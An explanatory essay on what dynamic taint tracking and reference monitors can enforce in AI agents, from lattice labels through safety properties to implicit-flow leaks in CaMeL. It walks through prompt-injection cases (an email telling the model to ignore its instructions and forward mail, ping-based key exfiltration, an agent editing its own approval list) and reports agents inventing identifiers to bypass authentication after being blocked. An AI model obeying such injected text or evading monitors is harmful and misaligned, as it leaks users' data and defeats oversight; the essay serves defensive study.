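# What dynamic taint tracking can and cannot enforce in AI agents

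## How an AI agent acts, and how labels on its data are tracked

Dynamic taint tracking is a computer security technique that controls where data goes while a program runs. The system attaches a label to each piece of data as it arrives, copies that label to anything it computes from the data, and checks the labels before it performs a sensitive action. Since about 2024, researchers have applied the technique to AI agents, programs in which a language model picks the actions and ordinary software carries them out. An agent that can read its user's mailbox and send mail needs some control of this kind, because strangers can send messages to that mailbox.

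A check blocks an action when a label breaks a rule. It is less clear what a passed check guarantees. It might mean that nothing a stranger wrote influenced the action, or only that the agent copied none of the stranger's text into it, which is a much weaker guarantee. To settle this, we need a fairly exact picture of how an agent works and what its labels record.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a hybrid of such models and conventional software: a memory, an outside environment, and tools, which are functions that read or change that environment. The developer describes each tool to the model, which can then answer in prose or with a structured request to run a tool with arguments it chooses. The application around the model decides whether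 to execute the request, as *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) points out. Taint tracking operates between the request and its execution.

Their example will serve throughout, with names added. Alice asks her agent to summarise her recent emails about Project X and send the summary to her manager, Carol. The agent then goes through these steps:

1. It puts Alice's request into a conversation history, after a system message that holds the developer's instructions.
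2. It sends the whole history to the model, together with the tool descriptions.
3. The model proposes a call to the tool that reads the mailbox.
4. The application runs the tool.
5. It appends the result, here the text of the emails, to the history.
6. It sends the longer history to the model, which now proposes a call to the sending tool, with Carol as the recipient and a summary as the body.

The application runs that call too, appends the confirmation and queries the model again. When the model returns a prose answer instead of a tool call, the loop ends and Alice sees the answer.

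Costa and colleagues divide the software that does this into a planner and a planning loop. The planner takes the latest message and returns an action, which is to query the model, call a tool, or finish. The planning loop then carries out that action. Their basic planner queries the model after every user message and every tool result, and makes every tool call the model outputs. The model's output therefore determines what happens next, and that output is based on the entire history, including any emails.

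### Prompt injection, and why filters give no guarantee

Suppose the mailbox also holds a message in which Mallory, a stranger, tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and forward the top email in the mailbox to Mallory's address. This message enters the history at step 5, and at step 6 the model may propose forwarding the email. This is prompt injection. It is called indirect because Mallory never interacts with the agent and only writes text that the agent later reads.

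Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they predict the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it, with no enforced separation between instructions and data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by keeping instructions and data apart, so the database engine can never interpret the data as an instruction. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be.

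An alternative is a filter that inspects incoming text for signs of an attack. Filters stop some attacks, but attackers can adapt, and there are unlimited ways to rephrase an attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed attack templates with a procedure that revised the injection based on the outcome of each attempt. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the strongest attack's average success rate across the defences rose from 21.7% with fixed templates to 41.8% with the adaptive procedure. Some of the defences that looked best against the fixed templates let through up to half of the adapted attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites an earlier study in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight published defences tested.

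A larger model may well resist prompt injection better. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) says that modern models resist obvious attempts to override their instructions, but that an attack needs to succeed only once. A measured success rate covers only the attacks that were tested, and an attacker can choose a different one. Asking the user to approve each action also has weaknesses. In *Flowsh*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's figure that users approve roughly 93% of the permission prompts in its coding agent, and pay less attention as the prompts accumulate.

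Taint tracking is designed for models that can make mistakes. Costa and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the agent's configuration and cannot see or alter the exchanges between agent and model, but can tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and observe the effects of certain tool calls. For instance, if the agent fetches a page from the attacker's web server, the attacker sees the requested address and anything the agent has written into it. The system therefore has to track who may have influenced each piece of data, because of the tampering, and who may learn it, because of the observation.

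### Labels, their order and the join

A label can record these two things, which security engineers call integrity and confidentiality. The simplest confidentiality labels are L for public data and H for secret data. Their order, L ⊑ H, means that information may move from L to H but never from H to L. The simplest integrity labels are T for trusted data and U for untrusted data, with T ⊑ U. Untrusted data ranks above trusted data because the order ranks labels by how much they restrict, and an agent may safely do fewer things with untrusted data.

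Data computed from two inputs gets the join of their labels, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. So L ⊔ H = H, and T ⊔ U = U. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Denning (1976) argued for both parts of this definition. If the result's label could be less restrictive than an input's, a program might be allowed to store a + b where it may not store a, even though the two are equal when b is zero. And if a and b may each flow separately into some place, a program can copy both there and combine them, so a rule against storing the combination would contradict the rules that allow the copies. A set of labels is a lattice if any two have both a join and a meet, the most restrictive label that is no more restrictive than either, but the tracking needs only joins.

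A system that tracks both properties labels each piece of data with a pair. The product of the two small lattices has four labels, with (T, L) at the bottom and (U, H) at the top. The other two, (T, H) and (U, L), are not comparable, because each carries a restriction that the other lacks. For example, a confidential company file is labeled (T, H) and a public web page is labeled (U, L). Text that draws on both is labeled (U, H), since it might leak the file and might contain an injection from the page.

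For an office "secret" is too coarse, because the rule depends on whom the secret is being kept from. A richer confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data, and the join is then the intersection of the sets. If one document is open to {A, B, C} and another to {B, C, D}, then

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

Three readers and three readers leave two. A never had access to the second document, nor D to the first, so neither may read a summary of both. A smaller set of readers is a higher label, and public data, which everyone may read, sits at the bottom. Integrity works the other way round if the labels are sets of possible writers. There the join is the union, and the same two sets would give all four people, any of whom could have contributed to the text. (Some papers draw the order the other way up. *APPA* (2026) pairs a reader set with a trust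 level and combines two pairs by intersecting the readers and taking the lower trust. It writes this as a meet, but the computation is the same.)

### The email example, up to the check

A source is a place where labelled data enters the agent, such as the tool that reads the mailbox. A sink is an action at which the system checks labels, such as the tool that sends mail. A policy states which labels a sink accepts. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The first covers consequential actions, which are tool calls whose effects matter enough that untrusted data must not cause them. The system permits such a call only if the call and all its arguments carry the label T. The second protects confidentiality by permitting a call that sends data out only if every recipient belongs to the data's reader set.

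The tracker also needs a label for what the model writes. In an ordinary program, it can observe that a value is the sum of two others. It can't trace a language model's output this way, because any sentence of the prompt may have shaped any word of the output. The basic tracker therefore assumes that the whole prompt shaped every word. It keeps a context label, which is the join of the labels of everything in the conversation, and gives that label to each response.

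Suppose that Alice's company treats mail from colleagues as trusted and mail from outside as untrusted, and that an email's readers are its sender and recipients. Bob and Erin have each emailed Alice about Project X and copied Carol. Alice's request counts as trusted and public, the usual default.

| What enters the conversation | Its own label | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's request | T, everyone | T, everyone |
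| The model's request to read the mailbox | T, everyone | T, everyone |
| Bob's email | T, {Alice, Bob, Carol} | T, {Alice, Bob, Carol} |
| Erin's email | T, {Alice, Carol, Erin} | T, {Alice, Carol} |
| Mallory's email | U, {Alice, Mallory} | U, {Alice} |
| The model's request to send | U, {Alice} | U, {Alice} |

If the injection causes the model to request a call that sends mail to Mallory, the call fails both policies because the context is untrusted and Mallory is not among the readers. The policies block the call even if nobody has recognised Mallory's text as an attack.

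The call also fails if the model ignores Mallory's email and tries to send an honest summary to Carol, because the labels are the same. Without Mallory's email, the call would have passed, because the context would have been trusted and Carol would have been a permitted reader. Labelling strangers' mail as public would make Carol a permitted reader again, but the integrity policy would still block the call. Costa and colleagues are stricter and assume that any mailbox contains untrusted data, so in their basic planner, sending the honest summary violates the integrity policy whether or not an attacker has written. Better planners can complete some of these tasks by keeping the emails out of the conversation or by having them read by a quarantined model, which cannot call tools.

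If Alice's company dropped the integrity policy and kept only the reader sets, it would still limit what an injection can disclose, and to whom. It would not stop Mallory from steering the agent into sending Carol something false, wherever the labels allow Carol to read it. Reader sets also catch leaks that involve no attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an agent answering a user's mail. One colleague has sent quarterly sales figures, and a curious colleague who is not yet cleared to see them has also written. Once the agent has read both emails, only the user remains in the reader set, so a reply to the curious colleague needs the user's approval.

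Labels can also build up over several calls. In the scenario Microsoft uses to present its release, an agent sorts bug reports in a public code repository, and one report contains an instruction to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a comment. When the agent reads the report, the context becomes untrusted. The model follows the instruction and requests the file. The system allows this because reading the file doesn't disclose anything yet, but the context now becomes private as well. When the model then tries to post the comment, the system blocks the call at the sink, because the posting tool accepts only public data.

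A label of this kind records only possible influence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. A call can still be unwise even when all its labels are trusted.

### From program variables to agents

In 1976, Denning objected that existing access controls governed who could open a file but not where its contents went afterwards, and proposed a lattice of security classes to control that flow. Denning also described Fenton's paper design for a machine that kept a security tag with each storage location and checked the tags as it ran.

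Programming languages later adopted a simpler version that tracked only integrity. The scripting language Perl has a taint mode that marks command-line arguments, environment variables and all file input as tainted, spreads the mark through expressions, and halts the program if tainted data reaches a command that starts a shell or changes files. Its documentation describes taint mode as "intended to prevent stupid mistakes, not to remove the need for thought". Ruby copied the feature. Naruse proposed removing it in *Remove $SAFE, taint and trust*, arguing that hardly anyone used it and that input libraries did not mark their data, so the checks had nothing to catch.

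On phones, the concern was confidentiality. In *TaintDroid*, Enck, Gilbert and colleagues (2010) modified Android to label data such as location and device identifiers and to report when an app sent that data over the network. They ran 30 popular apps and recorded 105 such transmissions. They judged 37 clearly legitimate and the other 68, from 20 apps, potential misuse. They acknowledged that an app could evade the tracker by leaking data through its choice of branches (an implicit flow) instead of copying it.

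Taint trackers were already in wide use when Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues published *Explicit Secrecy*, but hardly anybody had written down what the trackers were supposed to guarantee. The paper formally defines that guarantee for programs.

Researchers began applying taint tracking to AI agents soon after agents appeared. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) treated prompt injection as an information-flow problem and cited Denning's paper. In 2025, Costa and colleagues presented a formal model and a planner named Fides, which Microsoft released as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework in May 2026. In November 2026, Kim, Trampert and colleagues used their system, Flowsh, to extend the tracking to shell commands, whose effects are hard to predict before they run.

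Schoepe's question is harder to answer for these systems than it was for Perl. A programmer writes a Perl script's instructions before any outside data arrives, and the tracker follows the data through them. In Alice's agent, the model chooses each instruction after reading the mail, including Mallory's, so the tracker has no fixed script to follow the data through.

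## What a monitor that watches one run can enforce

Alice's agent has no fixed script, but ordinary software carries out every action and can block a call regardless of why the model proposed it. This raises a question that predates language models: which rules can a component enforce if it can observe a program's actions one at a time and stop the program, but has no other information about it?

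### The reference monitor

Security engineers call such a component a reference monitor. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described it for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. Some of them could write and run any program they liked, so Anderson's panel assumed that a program might be hostile and put the defence outside it. The monitor checks each attempt to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. Anderson set three requirements:

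- The monitor must check every such attempt.
- Nobody must be able to tamper with it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

GCOS III, an operating system of the time, failed all three. The hardware confined a user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check switched off, even when doing input and output for the user. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would not have helped, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse and testers had broken into it several times.

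In an agent, the language model takes the place of the hostile program. *Agenra* (2026) presents an authorisation system for agents that aims to block forbidden calls even when the agent proposes them deliberately. The model can then be arbitrarily large and opaque, as long as it stays outside the monitor.

It is hard for a monitor to check every action an agent takes. The monitor in *Causality Laundering* (2026) is the only connection between the model and the tool server, so every tool call has to pass through it. But an agent can also act without calling a tool. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which ChatGPT's Mac app displayed an invisible image whose web address contained the user's data. Fetching the image sent the data to the attacker, and a monitor that checked only tool calls would have missed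 it. When an agent operates a browser, a monitor can intercept every click but can't tell from the clicks which one sends a message, so one system that the paper discusses checks the resulting web requests instead.

Tampering is also a practical risk because many agents can edit files. In another case, a prompt injection caused the coding agent Amp to edit its own settings file and add malicious commands to the list of those that ran without approval. *Agenra* avoids this by letting the agent request calls but not change the policy or issue approvals.

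The size requirement rules out a language model as the monitor. According to *Tether* (2026), many production systems have a second model review proposed commands. Nobody can test such a reviewer completely, and like a filter it makes some errors that an attacker can exploit. *Agenra* instead checks calls with a small core of functions that carry proofs, written in the proof language Lean. Even this kind of monitor can enforce only the rules it has. If its policy trusts the company directory and an attacker has corrupted the directory, the monitor will follow the policy and approve the wrong address.

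With taint tracking, the monitor also includes the code that assigns and joins labels. A wrong label defeats a correct check.

### Schneider's argument

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out what a monitor can enforce if it meets all of Anderson's requirements. He considered mechanisms that observe a program's steps and terminate the program when it is about to break a policy. These mechanisms have no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done with other inputs.

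Schneider defined a policy as any condition on the whole set of runs a system can produce, then narrowed the definition to policies that a monitor can enforce. Here, S is the set of runs, P is the policy, and p is the test that the monitor applies to a single run.

1. **The monitor judges one run at a time.** So S satisfies P exactly when p(σ) holds for every run σ in S. Any policy that compares runs with one another is already out of reach.
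2. **A bad beginning stays bad.** If p(τ) fails for a finite run τ, then p(τσ) fails for every continuation σ. The monitor can't let a violation pass in the hope that a later step will repair it, because the program might stop before that step.
3. **The monitor must reject at some finite point.** If p(σ) fails, it already fails for some finite prefix of σ. A monitor that had to wait forever to detect a violation would never act.

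A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property, which is a condition on single runs whose violation always shows at some finite point and cannot be undone. Monitors of this kind can therefore enforce only safety properties. It follows that blocking more runs never breaks a safety property, and that several monitors working together enforce all of their policies.

A monitor can't necessarily enforce every safety property. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider found in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006) that Schneider's conditions give only an upper limit on what a monitor can enforce, because the monitor's own intervention must also obey the policy. For example, the rule that an agent must write a log entry before it stops is a safety property, because stopping without an entry violates it at a definite moment. But a monitor that can only stop the agent can't enforce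 this rule, since stopping the agent may itself violate it.

Most agent monitors refuse a disallowed call, return an error and leave the agent running, and the model tries something else. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) analyses gates of this kind, which allow or refuse each call before it runs. Schneider considered notifying the program instead of terminating it, and concluded that this doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable policies. But a monitor that leaves the agent running has to withstand repeated attempts. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models found other unsafe routes after a monitor blocked the direct one, and invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks.

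### A security automaton for Alice's mailbox

Schneider also gave a standard form for these monitors, the security automaton. It has a set of states and a rule for moving between them as actions arrive. If the current state has no transition for the next action, the monitor blocks that action. His first example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file.

The equivalent policy for Alice's agent is "no external email after an untrusted read", which a monitor can enforce with two states. The agent starts in Clean and moves to Exposed when it reads something untrusted.

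| State | Reads trusted data | Reads untrusted data | Emails a colleague | Emails an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Exposed | Clean | Clean |
| Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | no transition, so blocked |

Now add Dana, who works for a supplier, and let the agent attempt the same four actions in two different orders.

| Step | First run | State afterwards | Second run | State afterwards |
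|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads Bob's email | Clean | Reads Bob's email | Clean |
| 2 | Emails Dana | Clean | Reads Mallory's email | Exposed |
| 3 | Reads Mallory's email | Exposed | Emails Carol | Exposed |
| 4 | Emails Carol | Exposed | Emails Dana | blocked |

The automaton allows all of the first run, because the agent wrote to Dana before it read anything of Mallory's. In the second run it blocks the email to Dana, even if the message contains only a meeting time. It allows the email to Carol in both runs because this policy covers only outsiders, even though Mallory may have influenced the email's contents.

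These two states are the integrity labels. Clean is a context label of T, Exposed is a context label of U, and reading something moves the automaton to the join of the current context label and the label of what was read. The same construction works for any set of labels, with one state per label and no transition for a sink from a label that its policy rejects. So the basic tracker that Costa and colleagues describe is a security automaton, and the property it directly enforces is a safety property.

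*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) instead uses a capability monitor whose state is the set of tools the agent may still use. An untrusted read removes a fixed group of tools, and a trusted input can add some. If external email is the only tool in the removed group and trusted inputs never restore it, this monitor behaves exactly like the table.

An automaton is only as good as its definitions of the actions. Schneider warned that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them deeply buried, and that the definition of sending has to include them all. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, supplied an example that Christodorescu and colleagues recount. It asked for approval before running many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it ran `ping` without asking. An injected instruction had the agent read secret keys from a file and put them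 into the domain name for `ping` to look up, and the lookup carried the keys to the attacker's server. (*Tether* works out what a shell command does from the system calls it makes.)

### A spending cap, a promised answer and a kept secret

Suppose Alice lets the agent spend at most $500 in a run. The monitor's state is the total spent so far. The agent spends $200 and then $250, bringing the total to $450. It then proposes a payment of $80, which the monitor blocks because it would bring the total to $530. The cap is a safety property because once a run has exceeded it, nothing later in the run can undo the violation.

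If Alice cared only about spending net of refunds at the end of the run, an agent at $530 would not yet have broken the cap, because it could still return something. The monitor could instead enforce the cap on gross payments. This would guarantee the net cap too, but it would also block some runs in which a later refund would have brought net spending back within the cap.

Now suppose that Alice wants every request to be answered eventually. However long a request has waited, the answer could still come next, so no finite run violates this rule. The rule is a liveness property. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a liveness property as one that every finite run can be extended to satisfy. A monitor that can only block actions or halt the agent cannot make the agent answer. A deadline of ten steps would turn the rule into a safety property, and the monitor could enforce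 it by halting the agent when the ten steps run out, but the request would still go unanswered.

Every condition on single runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In "Answer every request without spending more than $500", the monitor can enforce only the spending limit, which is the safety property. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* finds the same gap in practice, where systems that block unsafe actions do not ensure that the agent completes its task safely.

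The third policy is that secrets do not affect public output. Suppose the agent reads a confidential file about whether a merger will go ahead, and then publishes the time of Friday's staff meeting. In the run that takes place, the file says yes and the agent publishes 3 p.m. Whether this breaks the policy depends on what the agent would have published if the file had said no. If it would still have published 3 p.m., the secret had no effect. If it would have published 4 p.m., anyone who knows how the agent behaves can infer from the meeting time whether the merger will go ahead. The run that takes place is the same in both cases, so no test on that run can tell them apart.

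Keeping records across sessions would not help either. A monitor that carries Alice's spending total over from one day to the next only treats several days as one long run. The run that matters here is one in which the same file held a different secret on the same day, and the records cannot include it because it never happened.

### Hyperproperties

Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term hyperproperty for conditions of this sort. An ordinary property P is a set of runs, and a system with the set of runs S satisfies it if every run in S belongs to P (S ⊆ P). A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of runs, and the system satisfies it if S as a whole is a member of H (S ∈ H). A single run may not be enough to confirm or refute a hyperproperty. The merger example concerns noninterference, the requirement that changing protected inputs changes nothing an observer can see. A hyperproperty that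 doesn't involve secrets is "the mean response time over all runs is under one second", since whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

Blocking runs can make a system violate a hyperproperty it previously satisfied, but never a safety property. Clarkson and Schneider imagine a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing at random. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs reveals nothing about it. Removing every run except those that output the secret bit adds no new runs, but the system now leaks the secret every time. A monitor works by removing runs, so it can cause such a leak if it removes the wrong ones.

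Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty a safety hyperproperty if every violation can be shown with a finite set of finite runs. A system that satisfies a safety hyperproperty still satisfies it after some of its runs are removed. Where two runs are enough to show a violation, an analyst can treat two copies of the system as a single larger system and check an ordinary safety property of the pair, such as that two copies which look alike to the public at the start continue to look alike. This is a good way to verify a system, but a monitor attached to Alice's agent has access to only one copy, with the secrets it happens to hold.

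*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies these limits to agents. It classifies recent defences, including taint-tracking planners, as monitors of single executions, and concludes that they cannot enforce policies that relate several runs.

### Monitors that can do more than block

Schneider's monitor is deliberately simple. Later work gave it further powers, and also took account of a power that real monitors often lack.

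Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied edit automata, which are monitors that can suppress or insert actions. They required such a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of runs that already obey. For example, an agent that moves money between two accounts in a company's ledger makes two entries, and the books don't balance until the second. A monitor that can only allow an action or halt the run must either block the first entry, which prevents every legitimate transfer, or allow it and risk the agent stopping before the second. An edit automaton can hold back the first entry while reporting to the agent that it succeeded, then make both entries when the agent attempts the second.

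This takes the monitor beyond safety properties, since a run that is bad after one step becomes good after the next. The monitor can also enforce some liveness properties, such as the rule that an agent which does anything must eventually write an audit record. It holds back every action until the agent writes the record, so if the agent never does, none of its actions take effect. Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce any reasonable policy under which an endless run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are acceptable.

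Designers of agent systems have adopted the idea of a monitor that edits an agent's calls. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) covers agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol. It specifies an edit automaton that suppresses calls over a rate limit and inserts a request for confirmation before risky ones. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the monitor can change a call's arguments, for instance by replacing a sensitive identifier with a token before the tool receives it.

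But holding back works only if nothing outside the monitor has to respond. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor can't wait for the reply to an email before deciding whether to send it. *Kairos* (2026) describes an agent monitor that stages changes to files and other state in an isolated area until it has validated them. The monitor can only delay messages to outside parties, because they can't be undone once sent, and the agent has to wait if it needs a response.

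Program rewriting can enforce some policies that no monitor can. Hamlen and colleagues consider a mechanism that changes a program before it runs. The new program must satisfy the policy, and if the old one already did, the new one must be equivalent to it. In their example, a folder contains a file whose existence is secret, and the policy requires an untrusted program to behave exactly as it would if the file weren't there. This policy compares two runs, and no monitor can enforce it. A rewriter can enforce it by changing the program so that any listing of the folder omits the file. The rewriter doesn't have to determine whether the original program would have reacted to the file.

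The same technique works for an agent that writes a script to carry out its task. Before running the script, the system can replace the function that lists project folders with one that leaves out the confidential projects. The script's behavior then can't depend on those projects' names, unless it can get them some other way. It also can't do any work that requires the names.

Real monitors also face events that they can't prevent. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) divides actions into those that a monitor can control and those that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. The paper compares two rules, both of which are safety properties. One forbids a login for three time units after a failed attempt, and the other requires a delivery within three time units of a request. A monitor can enforce the login rule by blocking early logins, but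 it can't enforce the delivery rule because it can't stop time from passing.

Likewise, a monitor can't guarantee that Alice's agent answers customers within an hour. It also can't stop Mallory from writing to Alice, but it can observe that Mallory's message has entered the conversation and block external email from then on, which is why the automaton above is enforceable. Similarly, if an administrator removes Carol from Project X, the monitor can't prevent that, but it can stop the agent from sending her anything more about the project. In general, Basin and colleagues require that the monitor be able to control the step that commits a run to a violation.

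### Enforcing a stricter rule instead

A monitor that watches one run still cannot enforce exactly the policy that secrets do not affect public output, but it can enforce a safety property that implies that policy. One such property is the rule that the agent may produce no more public output once it has read anything secret. The automaton for this rule has the same two states as before, with secret reads replacing untrusted reads and public output replacing external email.

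To see why the rule is enough, compare two runs that differ only in what the secret file contains. Assume that the request, the public data and the model's random choices are the same. Until the agent opens the file, it has received the same inputs in both runs, so it has taken the same actions and produced the same public output. It therefore opens the file at the same step in both. After that, neither run produces any public output at all. The public outputs match, whatever the file contains. (This assumes that outsiders can't observe anything else, such as how long the agent keeps working or which calls the monitor refuses.)

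Schneider noted that monitors said to prevent information flow all enforce a stricter policy, one that implies the absence of a flow but isn't equivalent to it. They therefore reject some harmless runs. At the extreme, a rule that forbids every action would keep every secret but be useless. Even the two-state rule rejects harmless runs. If Alice's agent reads the merger file and then tries to publish the canteen menu, the monitor blocks the menu, although it would have been the same whatever the file said. The monitor can't determine this from a single run, because doing so requires a comparison with runs in which the file said something else.

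## Noninterference and the flows a dynamic tracker misses

To tell whether the meeting notice leaked the merger, we have to compare it with what the agent would have published if the file had said something else. Noninterference formalizes this comparison. It dates to Goguen and Meseguer's work in 1982, and researchers still use it as the baseline for judging whether a mechanism controls information flow.

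### The definition

Take a program whose variables each carry a label, L for public or H for secret. Two starting states are low-equivalent if every public variable has the same value in both. The secret variables may differ in any way. Schoepe and colleagues write Γ(x) for the label of x and m(x) for its value in state m, so that

m₁ =_L m₂ exactly when m₁(x) = m₂(x) for every x with Γ(x) = L.

A program satisfies noninterference if any two runs that start from low-equivalent states produce the same public output. In the merger example, two such states differ only in whether the file contains "yes" or "no". If the program publishes 3 p.m. from one state and 4 p.m. from the other, it violates noninterference.

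Two finite runs like these can refute noninterference, but one run can't, which is why noninterference is a hyperproperty.

Noninterference for integrity replaces "secret" with "untrusted" and "public" with "trusted". The two starting states agree on all trusted data and differ only in untrusted data, and the trusted results must be the same. Alice's agent would have to send the same messages to the same people whatever Mallory wrote in the email. The mathematics doesn't change, because U is above T just as H is above L. Each leak described below therefore also lets untrusted data control a value that the tracker labels as trusted.

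### Runs that never finish

Suppose a program loops forever if the merger is on and otherwise publishes "done". An observer who waits long enough without seeing "done" can guess that the merger is on. Termination-insensitive noninterference permits this leak because it requires equal public outputs only when both runs finish.

Taken literally, that would also allow a program that publishes every secret and then loops forever. Russo and Sabelfeld, in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis*, rule this out with a stricter condition for programs that produce output as they run. One run's public output may be shorter than the other's, but it must match the start of the longer output, and the shorter run must never produce public output again.

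A program can still leak a small secret by hanging. For example, a program might publish 0, 1, 2 and so on, and hang when it reaches a secret number. With secrets 3 and 5, the outputs are 0 to 3 and 0 to 5. The definition allows both because the first is a prefix of the second, yet an observer can read the secret from the last number. A four-digit PIN takes at most 10,000 outputs, but a random 128-bit key could take 2¹²⁸. Russo and Sabelfeld cite a general result that an attacker can't learn the secret this way in time polynomial in its length.

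They accept the weaker definition partly because termination is hard to control. Even in a language that rules out infinite loops, a program can crash when it runs out of stack space. A monitor that stops programs makes this harder, since whether it stops a program may depend on the secret.

### Explicit and implicit flows

Denning distinguished flows that pass through data from flows that pass through the choice of what to run. The first of these two programs has an explicit flow and the second an implicit one:

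```
merger := read("merger.txt")
note := merger
text := "Merger: " + note
publish(text)
```

```
merger := read("merger.txt")
time := "3 p.m."
if merger = "no" then time := "4 p.m."
publish(time)
```

In the first program, copying labels from data to data is enough. The file is secret, so `note` and `text` become secret, and the check at `publish` blocks the text. In the second, both times are constants in the code, so a tracker that only follows data leaves `time` public and allows it to be published.

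Anyone who knows the program can learn the file's answer from either notice. "4 p.m." means no and "3 p.m." means yes, even though the program never executed the conditional assignment in the "3 p.m." run. Denning pointed out in 1976 that information flows from the condition to the variable whether or not the assignment happens.

### The program-counter label

Fenton's tagged machine partly addressed this by labeling the program's position as well as its data. The position's label is called the program-counter label, after the register that holds the address of the current instruction. When the program enters a conditional, the machine saves the current program-counter label and replaces it with its join with the condition's label. The machine restores the saved label when the program leaves the conditional. Inside nested conditionals, the program-counter label is therefore the join of the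 labels of all the enclosing conditions.

A tracker can now label whatever a branch writes with the join of the data's label and the program-counter label. If the file contains "no", the second program enters a secret branch, "4 p.m." gets the label L ⊔ H = H, and the check blocks its publication. If the file contains "yes", the program skips the branch and publishes "3 p.m." as before. Outsiders see either "3 p.m." or nothing, so they can still infer the file's answer from silence, but termination-insensitive noninterference permits that.

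Fenton's machine did better on this program because its labels were fixed. If `time` is permanently public, the machine blocks the write of "4 p.m." to it inside a secret branch, and the program publishes "3 p.m." in both cases. Denning reports Fenton's proof that a machine with fixed labels doesn't need to check for implicit flows when a branch doesn't run. Sabelfeld and Russo, in *From dynamic to static and back*, later compared run-time checks with an analysis of the program text for a simple language and found that both guaranteed termination-insensitive noninterference.

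Fixed labels work poorly for agents because a conversation starts out public and becomes secret when the agent reads something secret, and nobody declares labels in advance for the variables in a script that a model has just written. Agent trackers therefore use flow-sensitive tracking, in which labels change with the current contents. This also accepts some safe programs that fixed labels would reject, such as one that overwrites a secret variable with 0 before branching on it, since the branch then reveals nothing about the secret.

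### An assignment that never runs

Changing labels create a new problem. In this program, `merger` is a secret that is either true or false, and the tracker uses a program-counter label:

```
temp := true; note := true
if merger then temp := false
if temp then note := false
publish(note)
```

Austin and Flanagan (2009), in *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis*, trace an equivalent program for both values of the secret. With the names used here, the values and labels are:

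| After line | `temp` if merger is true | `note` if merger is true | `temp` if merger is false | `note` if merger is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true, L | true, L | true, L | true, L |
| 2 | false, H | true, L | true, L | true, L |
| 3 | false, H | true, L | true, L | false, L |
| 4 | | publishes true | | publishes false |

If the merger is on, line 2 writes to `temp` inside a secret branch, so `temp` becomes secret. `temp` is now false, so line 3 writes nothing and `note` stays true and public. If the merger is off, line 2 writes nothing and `temp` keeps its public label. Line 3 then branches on `temp` and writes to `note`, which also stays public.

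Either way, `note` ends up equal to `merger` and labeled L. Both runs finish, so this violates even the termination-insensitive definition. The leak happens because the label on `temp` is H in one run and L in the other, depending on the secret, and line 3 turns that difference into a public value.

One pass through these lines leaks one bit, so a loop around them could copy a 128-bit key in a single run without counting through all the possible keys. Buiras, Stefan and Russo (2014) warn in *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* that naively adding changeable labels to a purely dynamic tracker can open a high-bandwidth channel.

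### From Fenton's machine to CaMeL

Fenton described the example in 1974, and Denning rewrote it as ordinary code, but later designers still overlooked the problem. Russo and Sabelfeld found the flaw in a 1995 scheme by Ørbæk for tracking whether data is trustworthy. In their counterexample, an attacker's value decides whether a loop writes to a temporary variable, and a second loop tests that variable before overwriting another. The overwritten variable keeps its trusted label even though the attacker controls its value.

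The same leak has now been found in CaMeL, an agent defence in which a language model writes a program for the user's task and an interpreter runs it with labels on the values. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) considers an agent that manages a bank account. If the agent's program emails an outsider directly when the balance exceeds a threshold, CaMeL blocks the email because the call is inside a branch that depends on secret data.

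But the program can use two variables, `tmp` and `rich`. When the balance is above the threshold, `tmp` is false, so the program skips the assignment that would set `rich` to false. CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch that runs, so `rich` stays true and public. A branch on `rich` then sends the email, and the recipient learns that the customer is rich.

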